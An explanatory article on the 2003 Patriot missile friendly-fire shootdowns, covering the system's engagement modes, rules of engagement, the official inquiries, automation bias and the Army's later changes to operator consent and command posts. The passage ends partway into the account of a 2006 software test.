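# Patriot after the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns: changes to rules of engagement, operating modes and crew training

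## How a Patriot battery decided to fire in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles. The Army fielded it in the mid-1980s to shoot down aircraft, and upgrades from 1988 onward let it also engage tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that follow a ballistic arc to the target after their motors burn out early in flight. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Military sources call such friendly fire fratricide. At the time, the decision to fire went through a computer, two soldiers at a pair of consoles, a battalion post and, at least on paper, an Air Force headquarters in another country. In the years that followed, the US military changed who could authorize a Patriot shot, how much the system could do without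 a human's consent, how its software sorted the objects on the radar, and how crews trained.

### The battery and the commands above it

A Patriot battery, which Army manuals also call a fire unit, has one radar, up to eight launchers, a generator truck, a set of antenna masts and an engagement control station, the van from which the crew runs everything else. The radar steers its beam electronically, so its antenna does not rotate. The same radar searches the sky, follows targets and guides the battery's missiles. Batteries had two types of missile in 2003. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army handbook from 2000, a launcher holds either four of the older PAC-2, which explodes close to its target, or 16 of the PAC-3, which has to hit the target directly.

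During a fight, the van is the only part of the battery with people in it. An early U.S. Army field manual, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), describes the crew as an air defense officer and an enlisted operator at two consoles, plus a third soldier who runs the communications equipment. They cannot see the sky and instead watch a scope on which the computer draws a symbol for each track, the system's running record of one object. They can call up the object's altitude, threat level and the path it has flown.

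A battalion has up to six batteries. Its command post has a similar van, the Information and Coordination Central, where an officer called the tactical director works with an assistant to coordinate the batteries and direct their engagements. Data and voice links connect the command post to the batteries and to a brigade, or directly to the Air Force's control centers if no brigade is present. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, the tactical directors at battalion and brigade use one voice circuit to work out whose aircraft a track is, and their assistants use another to handle engagements.

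The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the British inquiry, describes a command split between land and air commanders. The land commander, at Camp Doha in Kuwait, had operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defenses. The Combined Air Operations Centre at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, under a three-star US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defense. Engagement authority, the right to order a shot, normally came from the Air Force side, but the rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defense.

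How much a battery could do by itself also depended on two settings at its console. One was the method of control. Under centralized control a higher post directs each engagement; under decentralized control the battery engages within its orders while the battalion monitors over a data link; and a battery that has lost contact operates autonomously. The other was the weapons control status, which comes in three grades in the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997):

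| Status | What the battery may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defense or on a formal order |
| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly |

The British inquiry found that the battery that hit the Tornado was operating autonomously, meaning it had no direct link to its battalion because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The term describes the battery's place in the chain of command and does not indicate whether the computer or the crew fired the missile.

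### From radar contact to launch

An engagement begins when the radar picks up an object. The weapons control computer in the van opens a track on it and keeps updating its position, speed and heading.

The computer then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery's own radar. It compares only the object's behavior and a few other characteristics with stored criteria for each type, so an aircraft that flies like a missile can appear on the scope with a missile's symbol. In 2003 the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent toward its base. The computer revises the classification as the track develops, and the British board thought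 the Tornado's would probably have changed if the crew had waited.

Identification is a separate judgment about whose object it is. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that triggers an automatic reply from friendly aircraft. In 2003 coalition aircraft used an encrypted form called Mode 4 and an unencrypted code called Mode 1. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder also fails to reply. The 1987 manual has six labels for a track, from "true friend" and "assumed friend" through "unknown" to "hostile". Operators can send the IFF signal again or assign an identity by hand.

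Classifying an object (deciding what it is) and identifying it (deciding whose it is) are formally separate judgments, but in practice each affected the other. The software treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the Ministry of Defence reported the board's conclusion that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented its classification as an anti-radiation missile. Classification also affected identification. Once the computer had classified a track as a ballistic missile descending on coalition forces, its identity was largely settled, since only Iraq had reason to fire one at them. A wrong classification could therefore lead to a wrong identification.

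Once the tracks are labeled, the computer determines which are hostile and threatening and the order in which the battery should engage them. Human judgment is supposed to enter at this point. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a decision cycle in which the radar detects and classifies the object, and people then apply outside information and context, check the target against the rules of engagement, and decide whether to fire.

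Sources disagree about how much time the Patriot crew had in the Tornado case. The Ministry of Defence put it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gave less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. Even a minute is little time for a crew with poor communications to find out what a battalion or an air operations center knows about one symbol on a scope.

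Once the operator or the software orders an engagement, the computer picks a launcher and sends it the launch command by fiber-optic cable or radio. The crew can fire one missile and check the result before firing again, or fire two, either as close together as possible or with a set delay. The radar then finds the outgoing missile and steers it toward the target. In the last stretch of a PAC-2's flight, the radar illuminates the target, the missile receives the reflection and sends its measurements to the ground, and the computer in the van calculates the final corrections. A PAC-3 turns on its own seeker as it nears the target.

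The crew can still stop the engagement after launch, but only one of the three override buttons listed in the U.S. Army's 1997 manual does this. HOLD FIRE destroys any missile already flying toward the chosen target. CEASE FIRE lets missiles in the air continue, and ENGAGE HOLD only prevents the system from launching at that target automatically. To save an aircraft after launch, an operator has to realize the mistake and press HOLD FIRE while the missile is still in flight.

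### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at a qualifying target unless an operator stops it, so it will fire even if the crew is inattentive or undecided. Both modes use the same radar, classification criteria and threat ranking, and operators have the same override buttons.

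Hawley regards semi-automatic Patriot as a modest step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous air defense missile, with more help from the computer but the operator still making the decisions. Automatic mode was a much bigger jump. Hawley traces it to Safeguard, a defense against long-range ballistic missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told him they had adapted the engagement logic from that system.

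Safeguard's designers were preparing for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. That was reasonable enough at the edge of space, where the targets would be incoming warheads and hesitating could allow a nuclear explosion. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, among friendly aircraft and other traffic, where a track is far more likely to be something other than what it looks like. Hawley calls the automatic logic "brittle" in that setting, meaning that it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The account of where the code came from rests on one engineer's remark to Hawley, but software built to intercept warheads would have the same trouble among airliners and returning bombers whatever its origin.

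His other complaint is that the automatic mode was mostly all-or-none, giving operators few points at which they could influence how the system chose and engaged targets. Crews could bar an automatic launch at a particular track or put the launchers on standby, but these controls could only block a shot. Crews could not, for instance, tell the software to treat a doubtful missile classification with more suspicion when friendly aircraft were coming home along the same route.

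The Army knew some of this early on. Hawley took part in the development studies of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when Patriot first entered service the initial guidance was that units should not use it. But ballistic missiles arrive fast, possibly many at once, and intercepting one involves too many steps, too close together, for a person to carry out or approve each one. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley sets aside the question of how many they actually hit. More important for later events, the Army came home pleased with the result and inclined to rely on automatic operation, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

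Hawley describes a gradual shift in the operators' job, over some 25 years of upgrades, from manual control to supervisory control, in which the machine acts and a human monitors it and intervenes when needed. The Army's training and staffing did not keep pace (the later changes to crew certification were partly a response to this), and crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

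The computer did not necessarily shoot down both aircraft by itself. Hawley writes that in the F/A-18 case the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. For the Tornado, the Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile after the IFF query went unanswered, but it did not name the mode. If the crew did authorize that shot, semi-automatic operation offered less protection than its definition suggests, because they were looking at the wrong symbol the computer had produced.

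### Patriot's job in Iraq

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and described its role as defense against tactical ballistic missiles. Patriot also had a self-defense role against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft.

The limits on firing at aircraft would have been a strong safeguard for friendly pilots if the software had classified every aircraft as an aircraft. Both of the aircraft that Patriot shot down appeared on the scopes as missiles, one of each kind that the batteries were there to stop, so the crews didn't know that the limits applied.

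The scale of the operation made some errors of this kind likely. Up to 40 US fire units were deployed, along with 22 from four coalition countries. In about 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board expressed this as a ratio of friendly to enemy objects of 4,000 to 1. With so many radars watching so many flights, the board put the number of occasions on which a Patriot unit might have observed a friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, a system that erred only once in a million times would still produce two incidents. The board thought that the "largely automatic" operating protocol, along with training crews to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and friendly aircraft far outnumbered them.

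Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. On the night of 22–23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed the Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and killed both of its crew. In April, another battery destroyed the F/A-18, which had been classified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. Commanders had by then been keeping launchers on standby as a precaution, but the battalion's tactical director had just ordered them back to ready. In the other incident, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. By Hawley's count, US units carried out 11 Patriot engagements during the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these successful and the ninth probably successful. The other two, 18 percent of the total, were against friendly aircraft.

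## The first restrictions and the reviews, March 2003 to January 2005

After the Tornado shootdown on 23 March 2003, Patriot commanders left batteries in automatic mode but ordered launchers onto standby. The system could still track, classify and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement. The practice was in force on 2 April, when a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18.

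Some critics wanted a harsher remedy. Joseph Cirincione, who directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the Army should have stood the system down until it knew why Patriot was hitting friendly planes. That would have left ground troops without a missile defense during the invasion. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in the three weeks before Baghdad fell, according to the Army's count in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Standby was a compromise between standing the system down and operating it as before.

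### How the standby practice failed

The battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had been seeing false missiles on its screens for weeks, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an account by a television reporter who traveled with the unit. In Kuwait before the invasion, its displays showed some friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles and, more often, showed missiles where there was nothing. During one alarm, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen similar false tracks, but nobody warned the units in Kuwait. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an information paper for the Army's air defense school, listed this failure to share anomalies among the lessons of the war.

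By 2 April the battalion had reached the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the way to Baghdad, where its intelligence briefings had predicted attacks with chemical warheads. Two F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission. US Central Command, which ran the war, later released a summary of its investigation, and the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also thought it had detected a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the operators at the other posts more confident that the target was a missile.

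Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because all three posts relied on the same kind of radar and software in the same crowded airspace. Hawley traces the false track to electromagnetic interference. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which was responsible for protecting US ground forces from air and missile attack, also thought that interference from the large amount of electronic equipment on the battlefield could have contributed. Interference can create false tracks on several radars at once, so a second battery reporting the same missile may be making the same error as the first.

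The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the computer had already classified the object as a qualifying target, and only the launchers' standby setting was preventing them from firing. Once the first launcher was ready, the system fired without a further order. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Riggs's sources said an operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object's speed matched a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

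Standby had delayed the launch without giving anyone the decision to launch. In semi-automatic mode, an operator would still have had to authorize the shot after the launchers came up. In automatic mode, an order that sounded like preparation removed the last obstacle to firing. (The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which makes the system wait for explicit consent.)

According to Riggs's sources, the display at another battery of the same battalion, about 100 miles to the south, reclassified the second F/A-18 from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers held fire while they examined the flight data, and the aircraft survived. They were able to take the second look that commanders had wanted because they had more time and were willing to delay carrying out an order.

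The published accounts of the shootdown disagree on two points that affect what needed fixing. The first is whether the "missile" Patriot tracked was really an aircraft. Hawley wrote in 2017 that there was no object behind the track, and that the PAC-3's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, failed to find one and locked onto the F/A-18 nearby. Hawley's 2007 review and CNA (2018), a research center that works for the US Navy, state instead that Patriot misclassified the jet itself. If the track was a phantom, Patriot needed to reject interference. If it was the jet, matching Patriot's tracks with those of an E-3 early warning aircraft would have helped, because the E-3 was already reporting both F/A-18s as friendly while Patriot held them as unknown.

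The accounts also disagree about the order. In Central Command's summary, as the Washington Post reported it, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, so people did take a second look and got it wrong. Hawley, CNA and Riggs all describe an order that only changed the launchers' status, which would explain why a precaution that relied on people pausing did not make them pause. The question may never be settled, because Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

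An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. It believed he had enough evidence after launch to terminate the engagement. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Central Command's investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not specify which ones. Central Command still decided against disciplinary action.

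### The withdrawal of engagement authority

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away all of Patriot's engagement authority, including the right to fire in self-defense. A battery could engage only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Riggs reported that battalions had previously been able to launch without higher approval.

Pilots had reasons to want the change. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the military analyst Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who, when a Patriot radar locked onto them, dropped chaff, maneuvered hard and called the radar control planes to get the battery to break its lock. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery in late March was responding to this kind of radar lock. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire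 problems* (2003), the battery's crew had left it running automatically so they could take cover, and it misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

The new rule would have covered both fatal shots. The battery that hit the Tornado had fired under its right of self-defense, and the battalion that hit the F/A-18 had not needed anyone's permission to engage a ballistic missile. But the rule also applied to real missiles, which leave little time to request permission. The 32nd Command estimated that a battery had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range rocket in Iraq's arsenal. In that time the crew would have had to notice the track, pass a request up through the battalion, wait for an Air Force officer elsewhere to consider it, and receive the answer. Some batteries had trouble reaching their battalion at all. The one that shot down the Tornado could do so only by radio relay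 through a neighboring battery.

Hawley judges that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot batteries fired no more missiles during the campaign. Luckily, they had no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody found out whether an approval could have come in time.

The order was also probably not the only reason the shootdowns ended. Riggs's sources said that on 3 April the forward battery's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was cut off from its command post. The battery still had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The Air Force kept its control over Patriot shots after the war, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

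### What the reviews asked for

The Army board examined both shootdowns, and a Royal Air Force board examined the Tornado's loss. The Defense Science Board and the Army Research Laboratory looked more broadly at how the Army built and used Patriot. Earlier, the Center for Army Lessons Learned had prepared a briefing, which Government Executive described in July 2003, and the Army's 32nd Command had written a history of the campaign. The Army board's reports and the full Defense Science Board report are classified, so the public knows them mainly through a summary and through extracts in Hawley's 2007 review.

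| Subject | Change requested | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator control | More human control over engagements | Defense Science Board, Army Research Laboratory, lessons-learned center |
| Rules of engagement | Self-defense rules that protect a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder | Ministry of Defence |
| Classification | Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Ministry of Defence |
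| IFF | Repair Mode 4; check each aircraft's transponder after takeoff | Defense Science Board, Ministry of Defence |
| Air picture | Share tracks among air defense systems; avoid isolated batteries | Defense Science Board, lessons-learned center |
| Airspace | Safe return routes for friendly aircraft | Defense Science Board, lessons-learned center |
| Training | Practice in judgment and in confusing situations | Army board, Defense Science Board, Army Research Laboratory |
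| Crews | More expertise; more senior officers in charge of batteries | Army board, 32nd Command |

Those who asked for more operator control disagreed about what form it should take. The lessons-learned center wanted crews to run Patriot manually and keep it out of automatic mode. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, rejected a general return to manual operation. They pointed out that Patriot had successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in automatic mode with operators monitoring, and thought modern air defense was too complex and fast for people to manage without automated support. The Defense Science Board wanted a "man-in-the-loop" approach, with operators aware of each engagement and able to control its major steps. It expected this to require new software and displays as well as new training.

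The main question was how much time a human decision would take. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, told SpaceNews in 2005 that operators could probably have more say without adding much time. That is plausible when the crew has a minute and only needs to glance at the object's speed. It is less plausible when several missiles arrive together, and the Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missile and air defense at the same time.

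The American and British findings on the rules of engagement were similar. In May 2004 Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, killing both airmen, had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day the British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defense rules, but that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without a working transponder. Disciplining the crew would not prevent a repetition, because a crew could follow the rules and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

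The British board had no power over Patriot, however, so the US Army would decide whether to narrow its classification criteria. The board's views on the rules and the criteria were findings about what contributed to the accident. The Ministry of Defence's published recommendations dealt mostly with British aircraft and planning. They also called for sending the full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what they did.

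The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had an unknown fault, most likely a power failure, and that some such failures might give the crew no warning. Crews had procedures for flying home without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command therefore asked for a cockpit warning that covered every type of failure, and for a test after takeoff in which a controller would query each aircraft and check that it replied.

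Electronic identification had problems beyond the faulty transponder. The lessons-learned center had already found that it worked too rarely in exercises, partly because so many radars were querying aircraft that their transponders became overloaded. The Defense Science Board made the same complaint about Mode 4 and was puzzled that such a well-known defect had never been properly fixed. The battery that hit the Tornado had a working Mode 4 interrogator, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1.

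Both bodies therefore also wanted procedural protection, such as reserved routes that friendly aircraft follow home. If an aircraft is on one of these routes, the crew has a reason to doubt a missile symbol even when the transponder does not reply. Planners have to take account of where the batteries are when they set the routes. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the British board thought it might have been sent another way if planners had considered the Patriots' positions and firing arcs. According to CNA, planners had set up no return corridors near Karbala.

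A shared air picture would have let a battery see what others already knew. The Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot, the early warning aircraft and the Navy's ships were poor, and that the systems were poor at recognizing when two radars were tracking the same object. A battery could be "very much alone." The rest of the force also needed Patriot's tracks. Douglas's paper noted that in Kuwait there had been no emphasis on connecting Patriot to the joint data network, although Patriot was probably the only system able to detect short-range ballistic missiles.

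The harshest criticism was of training. The Army board complained of "rote drills" instead of high-level judgment and called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard." Douglas said units concentrated on passing Table VIII, the step in the Army's numbered gunnery tables at which a crew qualifies for operational duty, and that this limited their ability to carry out their actual missions. He also found that soldiers knew little about the data they loaded when starting the system, or how those settings affected the way it fought.

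Drills alone may not teach a crew what to do when the display is wrong. The Army's lessons-learned center said that officers' skill at tracking other air traffic had atrophied because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. The British board noted that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. Better scenarios were hard to produce. Riggs watched a Raytheon trainer explain that he could not get Patriot to reproduce the false tracks for practice. The Defense Science Board nevertheless wanted simulations with "unbriefed surprises," events the crew had not been told to expect. The Army revised its training in later years. The 32nd Command's suggestion of more senior battery officers was another way to address the lack of judgment.

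### The Army Research Laboratory's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and fall reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not to have another analysis of the two nights.

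Hawley's explanation starts with what he calls undisciplined automation. Designers automated functions, and the Army adopted them, without working out how this would affect the operators. Operators had to do whatever the computer could not handle, but nobody had properly established what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. The Army assumed that operators would catch the system's classification errors, but it never tested that assumption.

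The next problem was misplaced trust in the system. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and it was not covered in training courses or unit procedures. Crews already had a culture of trusting the system, and personnel practices put inexperienced soldiers in key positions in the vans. The result was automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine that leads people to monitor it less carefully and accept its recommendations without thinking.

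Parts of this account are well supported. The British board separately described crews trained to engage early and trust Patriot. Hawley had also described the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But Hawley was explaining two incidents with a theory he already held, and he describes his causal model as broad and conceptual. The model explains why a crew would believe a false symbol better than it explains why the symbol appeared. The symbol's appearance also required a silent transponder in one case and possibly interference in the other. The battery that held its fire on 2 April shows that the culture did not determine what every crew would do.

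The laboratory gave Vane two recommendations in October 2004. The Army should re-examine its automation, the operators' roles and the command arrangements so that people could supervise the system effectively, and it should develop more capable crews and command teams. Effective supervision meant that soldiers, not the automated system, made the final decision to fire. A soldier who approved whatever the computer proposed would not meet that standard, even if the computer waited for approval.

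Hawley and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's distinction between sharing control and trading it. People and a computer share control when they handle different parts of a job at the same time, and trade it when one hands the job to the other. With trading, the important questions are when to hand over control and when to take it back. Switching Patriot to automatic mode for a ballistic missile is a trade. In Hawley's account of 2 April, the computer had control of the engagement while the tactical director believed he had it.

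### Why a small error rate mattered

A worked example illustrates how much the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles mattered in Iraq. Its error rate is assumed, so it does not measure Patriot's reliability.

Suppose that Patriot mislabels one friendly sortie in 20,000 as a missile, and that the battery fires every time. With the campaign's 41,000 sorties and nine real missiles, that gives:

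- False targets: 41,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 2
- Share of all engagements: 2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18 percent

The match with the real total of two shootdowns in 11 engagements proves nothing, because the assumed rate is close to the actual number of shootdowns divided by the number of sorties. The calculation is useful for showing how the share of errors depends on the number of missiles fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same software would still have shot down two friendly aircraft, but those errors would have been only about 2 percent of engagements and the system would have looked far more reliable.

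The computer's mistakes were much more common than the shootdowns. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, most of which led to no launch. Suppose instead that the computer mislabels one sortie in 1,000, producing 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Fewer than one in five missile symbols would then be real, and a crew that trusted every symbol would mostly be firing at friendly aircraft. If crews rejected 95 percent of the false missiles, they would still accept about two as real. If they rejected 99 percent, the expected number would fall below one.

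In the same example, a crew whose extra caution led it to wrongly reject 5 percent of the real missiles would let through about half a missile on average over the campaign. In April 2003, Patriot crews believed that any real missile might be carrying a chemical warhead.

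## Operator consent and the new command post, 2005 to 2010

The Army Research Laboratory recommended in 2004 that soldiers, not software, should make the final decision to fire. The following year Major General Robert Lennox, Vane's successor at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team to stay on and help carry out its recommendations, and the work lasted about five years. It produced Weapon Safe, a control that makes Patriot wait for an operator's explicit consent before it engages. The Army also tried a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at the battalion command post that would take over the decision to fire from the crews in the vans. In 2006 soldiers tested this command post with new software meant to fix the faults of 2003, and friendly-fire engagements happened again.

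### Weapon Safe

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that after the shootdowns some Patriot units routinely kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic engagements. He did not think this was a good solution. Weapon Safe had the same operational effect "but without the downside," and it required operators to consent explicitly before the system engaged a track.

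Hawley does not say what the downside was, but an obvious one, seen in the F/A-18 shootdown, is that readying a launcher as a precaution also freed the computer to fire. Weapon Safe presumably lets a launcher be ready while the system still waits for someone to approve a shot at a particular track.

The difference between Weapon Safe and semi-automatic mode is less obvious, because an operator has to authorize each engagement in both. The difference is probably how much the computer does before the operator gives consent. According to Hawley, intercepting a ballistic missile takes more automated support than semi-automatic mode provides. Standby left that support running. If Weapon Safe does too, the computer prepares the whole engagement and stops just before launch.

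| Setting | What the crew must do before a launch | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nothing | Patriot fires |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Return a launcher to ready | Patriot does not fire |
| Automatic with Weapon Safe | Consent to engaging that track | Patriot does not fire |
| Semi-automatic | Authorize the engagement | Patriot does not fire |

Pressing a button takes about a second, so most of the delay comes from what the crew does before pressing it. Hawley gives less than 10 seconds for the Tornado. In that time, a crew would have to notice the request, call up the track's speed and altitude, look at the IFF result and decide. It could hardly telephone anyone. With the minute in the British estimate, it might have had time to ask its neighbors. No public test result shows how many seconds Weapon Safe adds to an engagement.

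Weapon Safe addresses the F/A-18 shootdown much better than the Tornado one. A request for consent would have interrupted the sequence Hawley describes for the F/A-18, although a crew expecting chemical warheads might still have consented. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had apparently ordered the launch itself, so requiring its consent would have made no difference.

Public sources do not show when units received Weapon Safe. In February 2011 Hawley described it as a finished change and as part of the work that followed his 2004 report, but he did not mention it in his 2007 review of that work. Units therefore probably received it between 2005 and 2010, perhaps late in that period. Public sources also do not show whether crews must use it. In 2017 Hawley still described an automatic mode that needs no consent, which suggests that units can turn Weapon Safe on or off.

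### The Fire Coordination Center

Under Weapon Safe, the same people in the same van still made the decisions, with no more information than before. The Fire Coordination Center was meant to change who decided and how much they knew. Hawley compares it to the combat information center of a Navy Aegis cruiser, where a team combines reports from the ship's radars and radio links and directs its weapons. If the idea worked, the new center would become the "trigger-puller" for Patriot units, replacing the traditional pairing of the battery's engagement control station and the battalion's Information and Coordination Central.

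Hawley wrote that by introducing the new command post, the air defense branch was implicitly recognizing that "two people inside a van" conducting engagements was no longer viable. Human performance researchers define situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. A battery crew in 2003 could perceive a missile symbol, but to understand that the symbol might be a returning jet, it needed information from elsewhere, such as flight routes, reports from early warning aircraft and what other batteries were seeing. Two people watching one radar's picture had little chance of assembling all that during an engagement.

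Hawley thought that before the center could take over, it had to give its staff enough extra awareness to make their decisions more accurate, and do so fast enough. These goals conflict because every additional source of information takes time to consult.

Moving the decision to the battalion also makes each shot depend on the link between battalion and battery. The battery that hit the Tornado had no direct link to its battalion, so a Fire Coordination Center could not easily have helped it. A battalion post can also be wrong, as the one on 2 April 2003 was. A larger team would have helped only if it had brought in evidence from outside Patriot, such as the E-3's report that the two jets were friendly.

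The Navy's experience gave the Army reason not to rely on the room alone. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, which had such a center, shot down an Iranian airliner. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the Navy, after more than 10 years of research, concluded that good decisions depended mainly on situation awareness, which in turn depended on deep technical and tactical knowledge. Operators with marginal skills could not develop it, however sophisticated their equipment. The Navy also found that it had to train crews as teams as well as individuals. By that standard, copying the cruiser's layout would do little unless the Army also changed who operated the consoles and how it trained them.

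No public document records a decision to field or cancel the Fire Coordination Center. In 2007 Hawley still listed it among the beneficial changes "in the offing," along with a future command system for air and missile defense. The Pentagon's lists of Patriot equipment for 2007 and 2008 include the Information and Coordination Central and the engagement control station but not the Fire Coordination Center. The Patriot chapter of a 2012 review published by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, still describes the officer in the battery's van as responsible for every identification and for launching the missiles (Brooks, Ciavarelli et al., *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)*).

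Later descriptions also show that the arrangement the branch had seemed ready to give up was still in use. In 2018 the U.S. Army's *Japan Patriot battalion fields first operational Dismounted Patriot Information Coordination Central* reported that a battalion had received a version of the older command post that soldiers could move out of its vehicle. This post still sent identification and engagement orders to the batteries. The U.S. Army's *Patriot force halfway thru major modernization* describes three operators and two consoles in a fire unit, and an article by AFCENT, the US Air Force's command in the Middle East, describes a crew of three in the van judging whether they can engage a track. The third person runs the communications. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had modified the chain of command to increase oversight of engagement decisions. He does not say whether that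 change kept any part of the Fire Coordination Center.

### The 2006 test

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reviews weapon tests and reports on them each year, had already called for better testing of Patriot. In *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* (2004), the office reported that both the earlier operational test of the PAC-3 version and the Iraq war had revealed "significant problems." The existing simulator could test only one battery at a time, so the office wanted one or two more, enough to test a battalion. In *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2005), it wrote that a realistic test would load the system with representative numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

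The Army's next big opportunity was the limited user test of Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), one of Patriot's numbered software releases. In a limited user test, soldiers operate a new version before the Army fields it. According to Hawley, developers wrote PDB-6 to address many of the deficiencies, including classification errors, that had appeared in Iraq and were generally blamed for the shootdowns. The Army then expanded the test to cover changes in command and control, the most important of which was the Fire Coordination Center.

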